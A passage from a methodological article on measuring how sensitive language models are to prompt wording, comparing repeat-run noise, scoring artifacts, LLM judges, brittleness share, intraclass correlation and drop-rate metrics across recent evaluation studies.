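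This doesn't necessarily mean that training made the model worse at handling different wordings. Before training, its accuracy was only about 54 percent, close to guessing, so it had few reliable answers that a rewording could change. Jiang and Zhai also point out that the difference doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because they repeated only the original version. In the example with 90 and 70 percent, repeating only the first prompt would give an excess of 16 points, and repeating only the second would give −8. Getting the correct figure of 4 requires repeating both.

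Subtracting the noise can also make an unreliable model look robust. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) warn in *JudgeSense* that if a model often disagrees with itself on identical prompts, rewording can't lower its agreement much further. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but its answer changes with the wording on 20 percent of questions. If a random half of its answers were replaced by coin flips, the excess would drop from 20 to 5 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report the excess but don't interpret it when a model agrees with itself on fewer than 90 percent of identical requests. By that rule, the two untrained Qwen models in the table are too noisy to judge.

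Researchers also need to compare the two kinds of variation on the same scale. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues tested three hosted models on 150 tasks that require calling a software function with the right arguments. They turned off deliberate random sampling and ran each task ten times with the original prompt and five times with each of four variants. They report that changing the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating it. But these ratios divide the variation on single tasks by the variation in the average over all tasks, which is naturally much smaller. Squaring the standard deviations that they report for single tasks gives approximate disagreement rates for both kinds of variation:

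| Model | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the prompt altered the result no more often than running the same prompt again. Only a few tasks changed in repeated runs, so the figures are rough, but they don't support a general claim that random variation is negligible when sampling is turned off.

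### When the scorer rejects a correct answer

Repeated runs can't detect a scoring program that rejects correct answers written in a certain form, because it will reject that form every time. Hua and colleagues' *Flaw or Artifact?*, the main study of this problem, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under twelve templates, and the study compared two ways of scoring the answers.

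The conventional scoring depended on the benchmark. For three multiple-choice sets (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), it compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, which was possible only for the open models. Under one template, the model is supposed to begin its reply with "I have chosen option". A model following this instruction may assign little probability to any option as the next word, so comparing those probabilities may not reveal its choice. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the program counted the words that the response shared with the answer key, so "Fifty years" got only half credit if the key contained "50 years". For the mathematics problems in MATH, it extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. SimpleQA had no conventional scoring program.

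The alternative was to have Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent under probability scoring. The lower figure is what random guessing would achieve. The judge, as noted earlier, reduced the standard deviation across templates to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5 points, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

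Hua and colleagues also examined whether the models rank in the same order under different templates. They calculated the rank correlation for every pair of templates and averaged the results. An average of 1 means the order never changes.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
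| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | none | 0.81 |

The article emphasizes a higher correlation of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond with the judge, but that figure includes the three commercial models, while the conventional figure covers only the four open ones. For those four alone, the correlation with the judge is 0.50, so their order still depended considerably on the template. The MATH result suggests that a judge isn't always necessary, since a program that recognizes equivalent answers did just as well.

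Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average scores but much weaker for single questions. In the human grading described earlier, 27 percent of the questions from all six benchmarks had a correct answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. This happened even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average score hardly changed. Rigid scoring can't explain these differences, but some may be random, since each template was run only once.

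### How better formatting can look like lower sensitivity

Suppose an older and a newer model both know the answers to the same 80 percent of questions, whatever the prompt. Ten of twelve prompts ask for a simple format that both models always follow. The other two ask for an unusual format, which the older model follows half the time and the newer one 95 percent of the time. If the scoring program rejects misformatted answers, the older model scores 80 percent on the ten simple prompts and 40 percent on the other two, a spread of 40 points. The newer model scores 80 and 76 percent, a spread of 4 points. Measured sensitivity falls by nine tenths solely because the newer model follows the unusual format more often.

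Results for older models suggest that differences in scoring could distort real comparisons. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation across prompts was 14.1 points under conventional scoring but only 1.8 with the judge. For the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. They conclude that most of the variation had come from the scoring, so newer models didn't fix prompt sensitivity. A researcher who compared Llama 2's published results under rigid scoring with a newer model's results from a judge would probably find a large decline in prompt sensitivity even if only the scoring had changed.

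Stronger models often make fewer formatting errors. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B produced unusable output in 8.7 percent of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 1.3 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 0.1 percent. But model families also differ. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the required format almost perfectly when extracting answers from a text, while small Llama 3 models failed much more often. In *ABCD* (2026), most models followed the expected answer format in about 98 percent of replies, but the main extraction rule failed on 20 to 30 percent of replies from two DeepSeek models, often because spaces were missing.

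The newest models have not solved the problem either. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested leading models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad and found that formatting errors were still common. Cleaning up the replies before scoring them raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Rigid scoring can therefore also hide a real decline in prompt sensitivity if, as Hua and colleagues suspect, newer models write more freely and the scoring program misses more of their correct answers.

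But a formatting error is arguably a real error. If a program requires a function call and receives a sentence, it can't continue, however sensible the sentence is. So Chen and colleagues count malformed calls as failures. A model that formats its output reliably under every prompt is more robust in a way that matters to a company running such a program.

This is a good reason to measure formatting, but it doesn't justify treating better formatting as steadier reasoning. The relevant test for the company uses its own software's parser, since a benchmark's parser may reject replies that the software would accept. A person reading the reply usually doesn't care whether the answer is in bold. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, argues for testing formatting separately and not letting minor differences affect other scores. Researchers can do this by recording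 whether each answer is right and whether the software can read it, then calculating prompt sensitivity separately for correctness and readability.

### Can the judge be trusted?

A judge model can also distort the results. It hides a real difference between two prompts if it is too lenient and accepts a wrong answer, and it creates differences where none exist if it scores inconsistently.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using different instructions and levels of reasoning. The judges received the correct answers, and their verdicts were right 96.5 percent of the time on average. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90 percent of the judging setups agreed.

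The judges differed much more in the kind of mistakes they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. More detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points. Two studies could therefore use equally accurate judges with different biases.

Even a small judge error rate matters when the tested models are nearly always right. If a judge made random mistakes on 3.5 percent of replies, a perfect model would appear to have a disagreement rate of 6.8 percent. Real mistakes probably cluster on ambiguous answers, which would lower the apparent disagreement rate, but that rate could still exceed the true sensitivity of a very accurate model.

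Hua and colleagues checked their judge against human graders. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.92 across all six benchmarks, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. They also repeated the ARC-Challenge evaluation with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Most results barely changed, but the new judge reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's measured prompt sensitivity by a factor of four. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, while its average accuracy was nearly the same (95.1 and 95.9 percent).

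Judges can also be sensitive to their own prompts, as the Arena-Hard results showed. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judge models 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions, and ran each instruction twice to measure random variation. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, most when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching to an equivalent instruction could even change the majority verdict over 20 trials, though it tested only ten questions.

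These results don't refute Hua and colleagues. Comparing a reply with a known answer is easier than rating coherence, and they gave the judge the same instructions for all twelve templates, so differences in instructions can't explain variation between templates. Scoring differences are more likely to be mistaken for prompt sensitivity when a researcher compares two studies that used different judges or instructions.

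### Controls for a trend study

A study that claims a decline in prompt sensitivity should run every prompt at least twice on every model, with the same decoding settings wherever possible. It should report both disagreement between repeated runs and disagreement between prompts, because the difference between the two can make a noisy model look robust when reported alone. With 500 questions and twelve prompts, two runs require 12,000 answers per model instead of 6,000. If that is too many, halving the number of questions is better than omitting the repeats, since more questions make the estimate more precise but can't separate the prompt's effect from chance.

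Researchers must also score old and new models the same way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out that averaging over more questions, prompts or runs doesn't remove the effect of the scoring method. Researchers should therefore save the full replies and score them with both a rigid program and a judge. Saving the replies also lets them rescore an older model's answers after the company has withdrawn it. If sensitivity declines only under the rigid program, the cause is probably better formatting.

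The judge and its instructions should stay fixed, and the judge shouldn't be one of the tested models. Running it twice on the same sample of replies shows how much random variation it adds. People should also check some of its verdicts for each model, especially on questions where the result changed between prompts, because errors there directly affect measured sensitivity.

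## Dividing by the largest possible variance

Even if a study repeats every run and scores all replies the same way, a model that makes few mistakes can vary less than one that makes many. An obvious remedy is to divide the measured variation by the maximum possible at the model's accuracy. The result is useful, but it measures something different from the disagreement rate, and one can rise while the other falls.

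### Splitting the variance

Take one cell of the table of answers and call its value y, which is 1 or 0. Let p be the share of prompts under which the model answers that question correctly, and a the mean accuracy over the whole table. The cell's distance from the mean accuracy has two parts:

y − a = (y − p) + (p − a).

Now square both sides and average over all cells. Squaring the right side also produces the term 2 × (y − p) × (p − a), but this averages to zero, because p − a is constant within a question and the distances y − p cancel out. What remains is

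average of (y − a)² = average of (y − p)² + average of (p − a)².

This is the split given earlier, with the total variance, a × (1 − a), on the left and the within-question and between-question variances on the right. The brittleness share is the part of the total that lies within questions:

brittleness share = within-question variance / (a × (1 − a)).

The ratio is zero if the prompt never changes a result, and 100 percent if the model solves each question under the same share of prompts. For the earlier table of four questions and three prompts, it is 0.111 / 0.243, or 46 percent.

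With so few prompts, this formula underestimates the share that a larger sample would show. Suppose every result is a coin toss, so that the true share is 100 percent. With two prompts, the results agree on half of the questions, which then seem to have no variance, and the measured share is about 50 percent. With twelve prompts it is about 92 percent. A model would therefore look more brittle in a study with more prompts. Using the disagreement rate avoids this bias:

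brittleness share = disagreement rate / (2 × a × (1 − a)).

The denominator is the rate at which two prompts would disagree if their results were unrelated. For the small table, this version gives 0.333 / 0.486, or 69 percent. With many prompts, the two versions give nearly the same value.

### Fewer disagreements but a larger share

Here is an invented example of an older and a newer model, each tested on the same questions with many prompts.

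| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Within-question variance | 0.06 | 0.019 |
| Disagreement rate | 12% | 3.8% |
| Brittleness share | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong answers that another prompt would correct | 15% | 38% |
| Correct answers that another prompt would spoil | 10% | 2% |

The disagreement rate falls by about two thirds, while the brittleness share rises by more than half. Both figures are correct. Within-question variance falls by 68 percent, but total variance falls by 80 percent, so the prompt accounts for a larger share of the variance that remains.

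The last two rows show what the share means for a user. They add up to the brittleness share (15 + 10 = 25 and 38 + 2 = 40). This holds for any model, because V / (1 − a) + V / a = V / (a × (1 − a)), where V is the within-question variance. The newer model's share is larger only because so many of its wrong answers would change. Its correct answers are much less likely to change than the older model's.

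The disagreement rate is the relevant measure for someone who runs thousands of questions through a model and wants to know how many results depend on the wording. By that measure, the newer model is clearly better. The brittleness share is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether success depends on the question or on the prompt. When the newer model fails, the question is less likely to be beyond its ability.

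### The intraclass correlation

Statisticians have long used the same split to judge how repeatable a measurement is. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-question variance divided by the total variance, so it equals one minus the brittleness share. It is 0.75 for the older model and 0.60 for the newer one.

If the older model answers a question correctly under one prompt, it has a 90 percent chance of doing so under another. If it fails under one prompt, its chance under another is only 15 percent. For right-or-wrong answers, the ICC is the difference between these two chances, here 75 percentage points. For the newer model the chances are 98 and 38 percent, a difference of 60 points, so its result under one prompt is less useful for predicting its result under another.

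Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the ICC to AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They repeated the same prompt instead of changing it, so their within-question variance measures inconsistency between runs, but the mathematics is the same. They ran most agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. The table below compares two models with web search. Its within-question variances and disagreement rates follow from the ICCs and between-question variances they report.

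| Test and model | Accuracy | Within-question variance | Disagreement between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.063 | 13% | 0.74 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.089 | 18% | 0.50 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.043 | 9% | 0.30 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.094 | 19% | 0.63 |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent by both measures. Slow searches may have caused some of this inconsistency, since the study counted any run over 120 seconds as a failure.

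On Level 3, the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. But GPT-5's runs disagreed about twice as often. GPT-4o's accuracy was so close to 0 percent that its results could hardly vary, and most of the variance there was lay within questions. GPT-5 solved some questions regularly and others rarely, which greatly increased the variance between questions. Level 3 has only 26 questions, so the figures are rough, but they show the invented example in reverse, with accuracy near the bottom of the scale instead of the top.

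Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers replacing one agent with another to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. Developers following that rule would reject the newer model in the invented example, although it makes an eighth as many errors and its results change less than a third as often. A fall in the ICC is a good reason to check the within-question variance, but not to reject a model.

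Using few runs per question also inflates the ICC in their data. GPT-4o's value on the easiest level of GAIA was 0.65 with two runs per question and 0.56 with 64. Their formula accounts for this decline, which they attribute to regression to the mean. Each question's average still contains some chance variation, equal to the within-question variance divided by the number of runs, and the formula counts this as a difference between questions. Calculating this effect from the 64-run figures gives an expected ICC of 0.64 for two runs. Subtracting the chance variation would remove most of the decline.

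### A correction from psychology

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people to rate their feelings on a scale from 0 to 100 several times a day. Someone whose average is 98 can't show large mood swings on that scale. In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues (2018) proposed a relative variability index, which divides a person's variability by the largest value possible at that person's mean. Their analysis with this index suggests that the strong variability of negative emotions considered a core feature of borderline disorder may come entirely from the higher average level of those emotions.

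Mestdagh and colleagues also explain why two simpler corrections are inadequate. Adding the mean to a regression as a control variable removes only a linear relationship. The regression also then estimates what happens when variability rises while the mean stays fixed, even though the two are related. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean works for quantities with a lower limit of zero, such as reaction times, but doesn't account for an upper limit.

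Researchers in other fields use the same denominator. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships* (2025) divides the variance of a quantity with two limits by (mean − lower limit) × (upper limit − mean), which is a × (1 − a) on a scale from 0 to 1. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* describes an index by Brown and Hauenstein that compares the variance of several people's ratings with the largest variance possible at their average. The index makes this comparison because raters automatically seem to agree when their average is near the end of the scale.

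The relative variability index can also be applied to a model's benchmark scores under different prompts. The largest possible standard deviation depends on the number of prompts. Mestdagh (2017) shows how to calculate it for a limited number of measurements in a supplement to the article. With twelve prompts and a mean of 95 percent, the standard deviation is largest when eleven scores are 100 percent and one is 40, which gives 16.6 points. A standard deviation of 2 points would be 12 percent of that maximum.

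But this correction is probably too weak for benchmark scores. Suppose half of the prompts raise the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 and the other half lower them by 0.5. The standard deviation is then 11.8 points for a model with a baseline accuracy of 60 percent and about 2.5 points for one at 95 percent. Dividing by the largest possible standard deviation gives about 25 and 14 percent, so the more accurate model still looks more robust, although the prompts shift both models' log-odds equally. As accuracy a approaches 100 percent, the largest possible standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of a × (1 − a), while the effect of a small shift in log-odds shrinks with a × (1 − a) itself.

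### How a correction can cancel the signal

The relative variability index doesn't work on single questions with right-or-wrong answers. If a model succeeds in four of five attempts, the results are four ones and a zero, and no other set of five right-or-wrong scores has that average. The variance is therefore always the largest possible for its mean, and dividing it by that maximum gives the same number whenever the results are mixed.

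This happened in the preprint of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. With p as an agent's success rate over repeated runs of a task, Rabanser and colleagues calculated

outcome consistency = 1 − variance across runs / (p × (1 − p)),

and averaged the values over all tasks. (They added a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) They calculated the variance by dividing by the number of runs minus one, so with five runs the ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results. An agent that succeeds four times out of five gets −0.25, and so does one that succeeds three times. If all five runs succeed or all five fail, the variance is zero and the agent gets 1.

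Princeton University's *Methodology*, a page that documents the study's online dashboard, uses the same formula but sets negative values to zero. The average is then the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result. Tasks with mixed results always have all of the possible variance, although the page describes the ratio as measuring how much of it occurs.

The preprint claims that its metrics are independent of accuracy. The share of unanimous tasks is a legitimate measure, but it depends on accuracy. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of success in each run gets the same result in all five runs on 59 percent of tasks. With a 99 percent chance, it does so on 95 percent. The share also depends on the number of runs. At a 90 percent chance of success, doubling the runs from five to ten lowers it from 59 to 35 percent.

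A formula that avoids this cancellation is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)².

The measure is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when half of them succeed. Four successes out of five give 0.36 and three give 0.04, so it again distinguishes degrees of consistency. With few runs it is somewhat too high, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

This formula has a different problem, which is that it doesn't correct for the mean. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4 × p × (1 − p), it amounts to dividing the variance by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate, and subtracting the result from 1. Dividing by a fixed number only changes the units. In the invented example, 0.06 and 0.019 become 24 and 7.6 percent of the maximum, so the newer model's figure is still less than a third of the older one's. Dividing a spread by the full 100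 points of the accuracy scale doesn't correct for the mean either, though both divisions make measures with different units comparable.

As a result, the lowest possible outcome consistency rises with accuracy. An agent with mean accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², the value it gets if its success rate is the same on every task. This minimum is 0.04 at 60 percent accuracy and 0.81 at 95 percent. If the invented models were agents and the variation came from repeated runs, the older one would score 0.76 and the newer one 0.92, which looks like a clear gain in consistency.

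Measuring how far each agent is above its minimum reverses the comparison. The older agent's outcome consistency is 0.72 above its minimum, which is 75 percent of the 0.96 between that minimum and 1. The newer agent's is 0.114 above its minimum, which is 60 percent of the possible 0.19. These percentages equal the two ICCs, so subtracting the minimum and rescaling turns outcome consistency into the ICC. The correction works here because it compares the average over all tasks with the overall accuracy, instead of dividing each task's variance by a number calculated from the same few results.

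### What Brittlebench found

*Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta, EPFL and Northeastern University, is the main study that uses the brittleness share for prompt sensitivity. Its October 2026 version covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The main comparison uses six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA) and 15 kinds of changes to the prompt, in four groups:

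- Word-level changes introduce typos, delete common words such as "of", add spaces, or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both freely.

Some of these changes are severe. By default, each word has a 50 percent chance of getting a typo. To check whether the questions could still be answered, the researchers had GPT-5 judge 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes. It flagged only five as having lost crucial information, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 94 percent of cases.

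The table below shows each model's accuracy on the original prompts and how many percentage points that accuracy drops under the most harmful change in each group. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
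| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's scores by similar amounts, while paraphrases had little harmful effect except on GPT-5. The differences between models are uncertain because six benchmarks are a small sample. For example, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5's word-level drop runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points. A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

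To calculate a model's brittleness share, *Brittlebench* adds up the within-question variances from all benchmarks and divides by the sum of the total variances. This gives less weight to nearly solved benchmarks than averaging the shares would. If a model had a share of 50 percent on a benchmark with 98 percent accuracy and 25 percent on one with 60 percent accuracy, the average share would be 37.5 percent and the pooled share would be 27 percent.

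The pooled share was roughly one half for most open models, large and small, and more than 25 percent for the two commercial ones. Higher accuracy is unlikely to explain this gap, because the Qwen models were on average at least as accurate as GPT-5, and the largest Qwen model was more accurate than Claude. The commercial models therefore seem less sensitive to these changes, although a quarter of the variance is still a lot.

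A share of one half is compatible with drops of a few points in average accuracy because most of the changes on single questions cancel in the average. Qwen3-32B's average accuracies under the original prompt and the 15 changes have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Its square is only about 0.3 percent of the total variance implied by an accuracy of 80 percent. If Qwen3-32B's share is near one half, nearly all of its within-question variance must come from questions whose results changed in opposite directions.

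Some of these changes are probably random, since the researchers ran each prompt only once. They assume random variation is small when decoding is nearly deterministic, but didn't measure it. The comparison between models could change if some vary more than others from run to run.

Formatting errors may also have contributed. For multiple-choice questions, the scoring program accepted only an option inside a required answer tag. When the prompt contained worked examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent, well below what guessing would score, so many of its replies probably contained no readable answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37.2 to 0.9 percent because the model copied split words from the prompt into its code, which then failed even when its logic was right.

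The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning because of the cost of longer reasoning, so its results are weak evidence of how it behaves when it reasons for longer. To test whether reasoning helps, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to work through the questions step by step under three word-level changes to the prompts. These changes lowered its accuracy from 92.0 to 89.2 percent without the step-by-step instruction and from 93.0 to 90.6 percent with it. The drop was about 15 percent smaller with the instruction, but a × (1 − a) is also about 12 percent smaller at the higher accuracy, so higher accuracy alone would produce most of the improvement.

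The researchers also calculated the share of variance that lay within questions on each benchmark. It was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while on the other four, including ARC, differences in difficulty dominated. They attribute the high shares to saturation, arguing that models with similar competence differ mainly in robustness. This doesn't fit ARC well, which is much easier than GPQA but had a lower share. Guessing may partly explain GPQA's high share, since a model that guesses independently on every question has a share of 100 percent, however far it is from solving the benchmark.

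Finally, the share depends on which prompt changes a study uses. *Brittlebench* acknowledges that harsher changes would automatically raise it, so its figures can be used to compare models within the study, but they can't be compared with a share from a study that used milder changes.

### Where the share misleads

Near 100 percent accuracy, the brittleness share depends on a handful of questions. Suppose a model gets 5 of 500 questions wrong under each of two prompts. If it misses the same five questions both times, the share is zero. If only four are the same, the share is 20 percent, and if only three are, it is 40 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, one fewer shared mistake would change the share by less than 1 percentage point. If the model makes no mistakes, the share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

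Errors in the answer key have a large effect for the same reason. Suppose the three shared mistakes in this example are correct answers that the key marks as wrong. Removing those questions leaves two mistakes per prompt, none of them in common, and the share rises from 40 to 100 percent, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

A more basic problem is that the share depends on how many easy and hard questions the benchmark contains. On a benchmark of 200 questions, suppose an older model solves each of the first 100 under 80 percent of the prompts and never solves the other 100. A newer model does equally well on the first 100 but always solves the other 100.

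| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 40% | 90% |
| Within-question variance | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Disagreement rate | 16% | 16% |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brittleness share | 33% | 89% |

The share rises from 33 to 89 percent even though no question has become more sensitive to the prompt. The newer model has learned to solve questions that the older one could not solve, which removed most of the variance between questions. The rise from 25 to 40 percent in the earlier example could have the same cause, so it doesn't show that the newer model is more sensitive to prompts.

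Conversely, if a model does well on a benchmark, adding questions it never solves can lower the model's share without making it more robust. Large differences between questionnaire items similarly raise the ICC. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires five times in each of two languages and found high ICCs for most of them. The models tended to endorse statements about fairness and reject those about dominance or harming others. The same variation between runs would give a lower ICC on a questionnaire with more uniform items.

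Comparing models on the same questions is necessary but not enough, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and within-question variance along with the ICC. Readers can then see whether the within-question share of the variance rose because the results changed more often or because the total variance shrank.

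## Ratios, log-odds and comparison at equal accuracy

A poor prompt lowers an older model's accuracy from 60 to 50 percent and a newer model's from 97 to 93 percent. Which model is more sensitive depends on the scale used to measure the drop.

| Scale | Older model | Newer model | More sensitive | Newer model's accuracy if it were as sensitive as the older one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 4 | older | 87.0% |
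| Accuracy retained | 0.83 | 0.96 | older | 80.8% |
| Growth in errors | 1.25 times | 2.33 times | newer | 96.3% |
| Odds ratio | 1.5 | 2.4 | newer | 95.6% |

Accuracy retained is the accuracy under the poor prompt divided by the accuracy under the good one. Growth in errors is the error rate under the poor prompt divided by the error rate under the good one. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer under the good prompt divided by the odds under the poor one. For the older model, these odds are 1.5 and 1, so the ratio is 1.5.

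For each measure, the last column shows the accuracy the newer model would have had with the poor prompt if that prompt had affected both models equally. Its actual accuracy, 93 percent, is higher than the values based on points lost and accuracy retained, but lower than those based on growth in errors and the odds ratio.

### What each scale assumes

Points lost is the natural scale for counting mistakes. With a poor prompt, a company that sends 10,000 questions a day gets 1,000 extra errors from the older model and 400 from the newer one. Using points lost to measure sensitivity assumes that a poor prompt lowers every model's score by the same number of points. That can't be true in general, because a model that scores 5 percent can't lose 10 points.

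Accuracy retained is a suitable measure for someone who is paid for each solved task. With a poor prompt, that person would keep 83 percent of their income using the older model and 96 percent using the newer one. Using this measure means assuming that a poor prompt makes every model lose the same share of its correct answers.

Relative growth in errors matters to a team that repairs failures. A poor prompt more than doubles the team's workload with the newer model and increases it by a quarter with the older one, though the newer model still leaves far fewer failures to repair (7 per 100 questions, compared with 50). Comparing models on this scale assumes that a poor prompt multiplies every model's errors by the same factor. That is impossible for a model that is already wrong 90 percent of the time, because its errors cannot double.

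The odds ratio has no such limits, because odds divided by any positive number still correspond to a possible accuracy. Few users care about odds, but a researcher may want to know how strongly the wording affects the model, separately from the consequences. Measuring strength this way assumes that equally strong effects shift the log-odds by the same amount, as in the S-shaped curve.

The odds ratio is also the growth in errors divided by the accuracy retained, which for the older model is 1.25 / 0.83 = 1.5. When accuracy is near 100 percent, accuracy retained is close to 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the growth in errors. When accuracy is near zero, the error rate hardly grows, so the odds ratio is about 1 divided by the accuracy retained. A ratio of accuracies is therefore a reasonable substitute for the odds ratio on very hard benchmarks, but not on nearly solved ones.

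### Performance drop rate

Many studies of prompts report the performance drop rate, which is one minus the fraction of accuracy retained. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *PromptRobust* because they thought absolute drops weren't comparable between models and datasets with different baselines. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies the rate to a score for the overlap between a generated text and a reference text.

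The term "accuracy drop" can be ambiguous. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as either an absolute or a percentage difference, so a 20 percent drop from 60 percent could mean a score of 40 or 48 percent.

Zhu and colleagues altered prompts with typos, synonyms, irrelevant sentences and other changes, many of them chosen to do as much damage as possible. The average drop rate was 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for GPT-4. But searching for prompts that would mislead GPT-4 would have cost too much, so they reused the ones they had found for ChatGPT. Since prompts that mislead one model often work less well on another, the lower figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 was more robust.

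Rabanser and colleagues' prompt robustness score is the share of accuracy an agent retains when prompts are reworded, capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better on the rewordings. Like their measures of outcome consistency, this score depends on accuracy. If the rewordings lower the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5, a model that starts at 10 percent accuracy retains 63 percent of that accuracy, while a model that starts at 95 percent retains 97 percent.

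The cap adds a smaller bias in the same direction. Suppose rewording has no effect and an agent attempts 100 equally hard tasks once in each wording. By chance, its accuracy will sometimes be higher on the rewordings than on the originals and sometimes lower. The cap removes only the gains, so the average score is about 0.95 for an agent with 60 percent accuracy and 0.99 for one with 95 percent.

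In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) criticize the drop rate for treating gains and losses differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a rate of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7, so a few large gains can dominate an average. When the original score is zero and a variant does better, the rate is undefined. In one of their examples, Llama 2 wrongly answered yes when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but answered correctly when the question was in capitals. Studies that calculate the rate for each question have to leave out such cases, and so lose the very questions on which a variant helped.

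Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₂) − 2 × arcsin(√p₁).

The fifth scale is defined for all scores, and swapping them only changes the sign. Like the log-odds, it stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, but less strongly. In the opening example, the drop is 0.20 for the older model and 0.19 for the newer one, so the two are almost equally sensitive on this scale.

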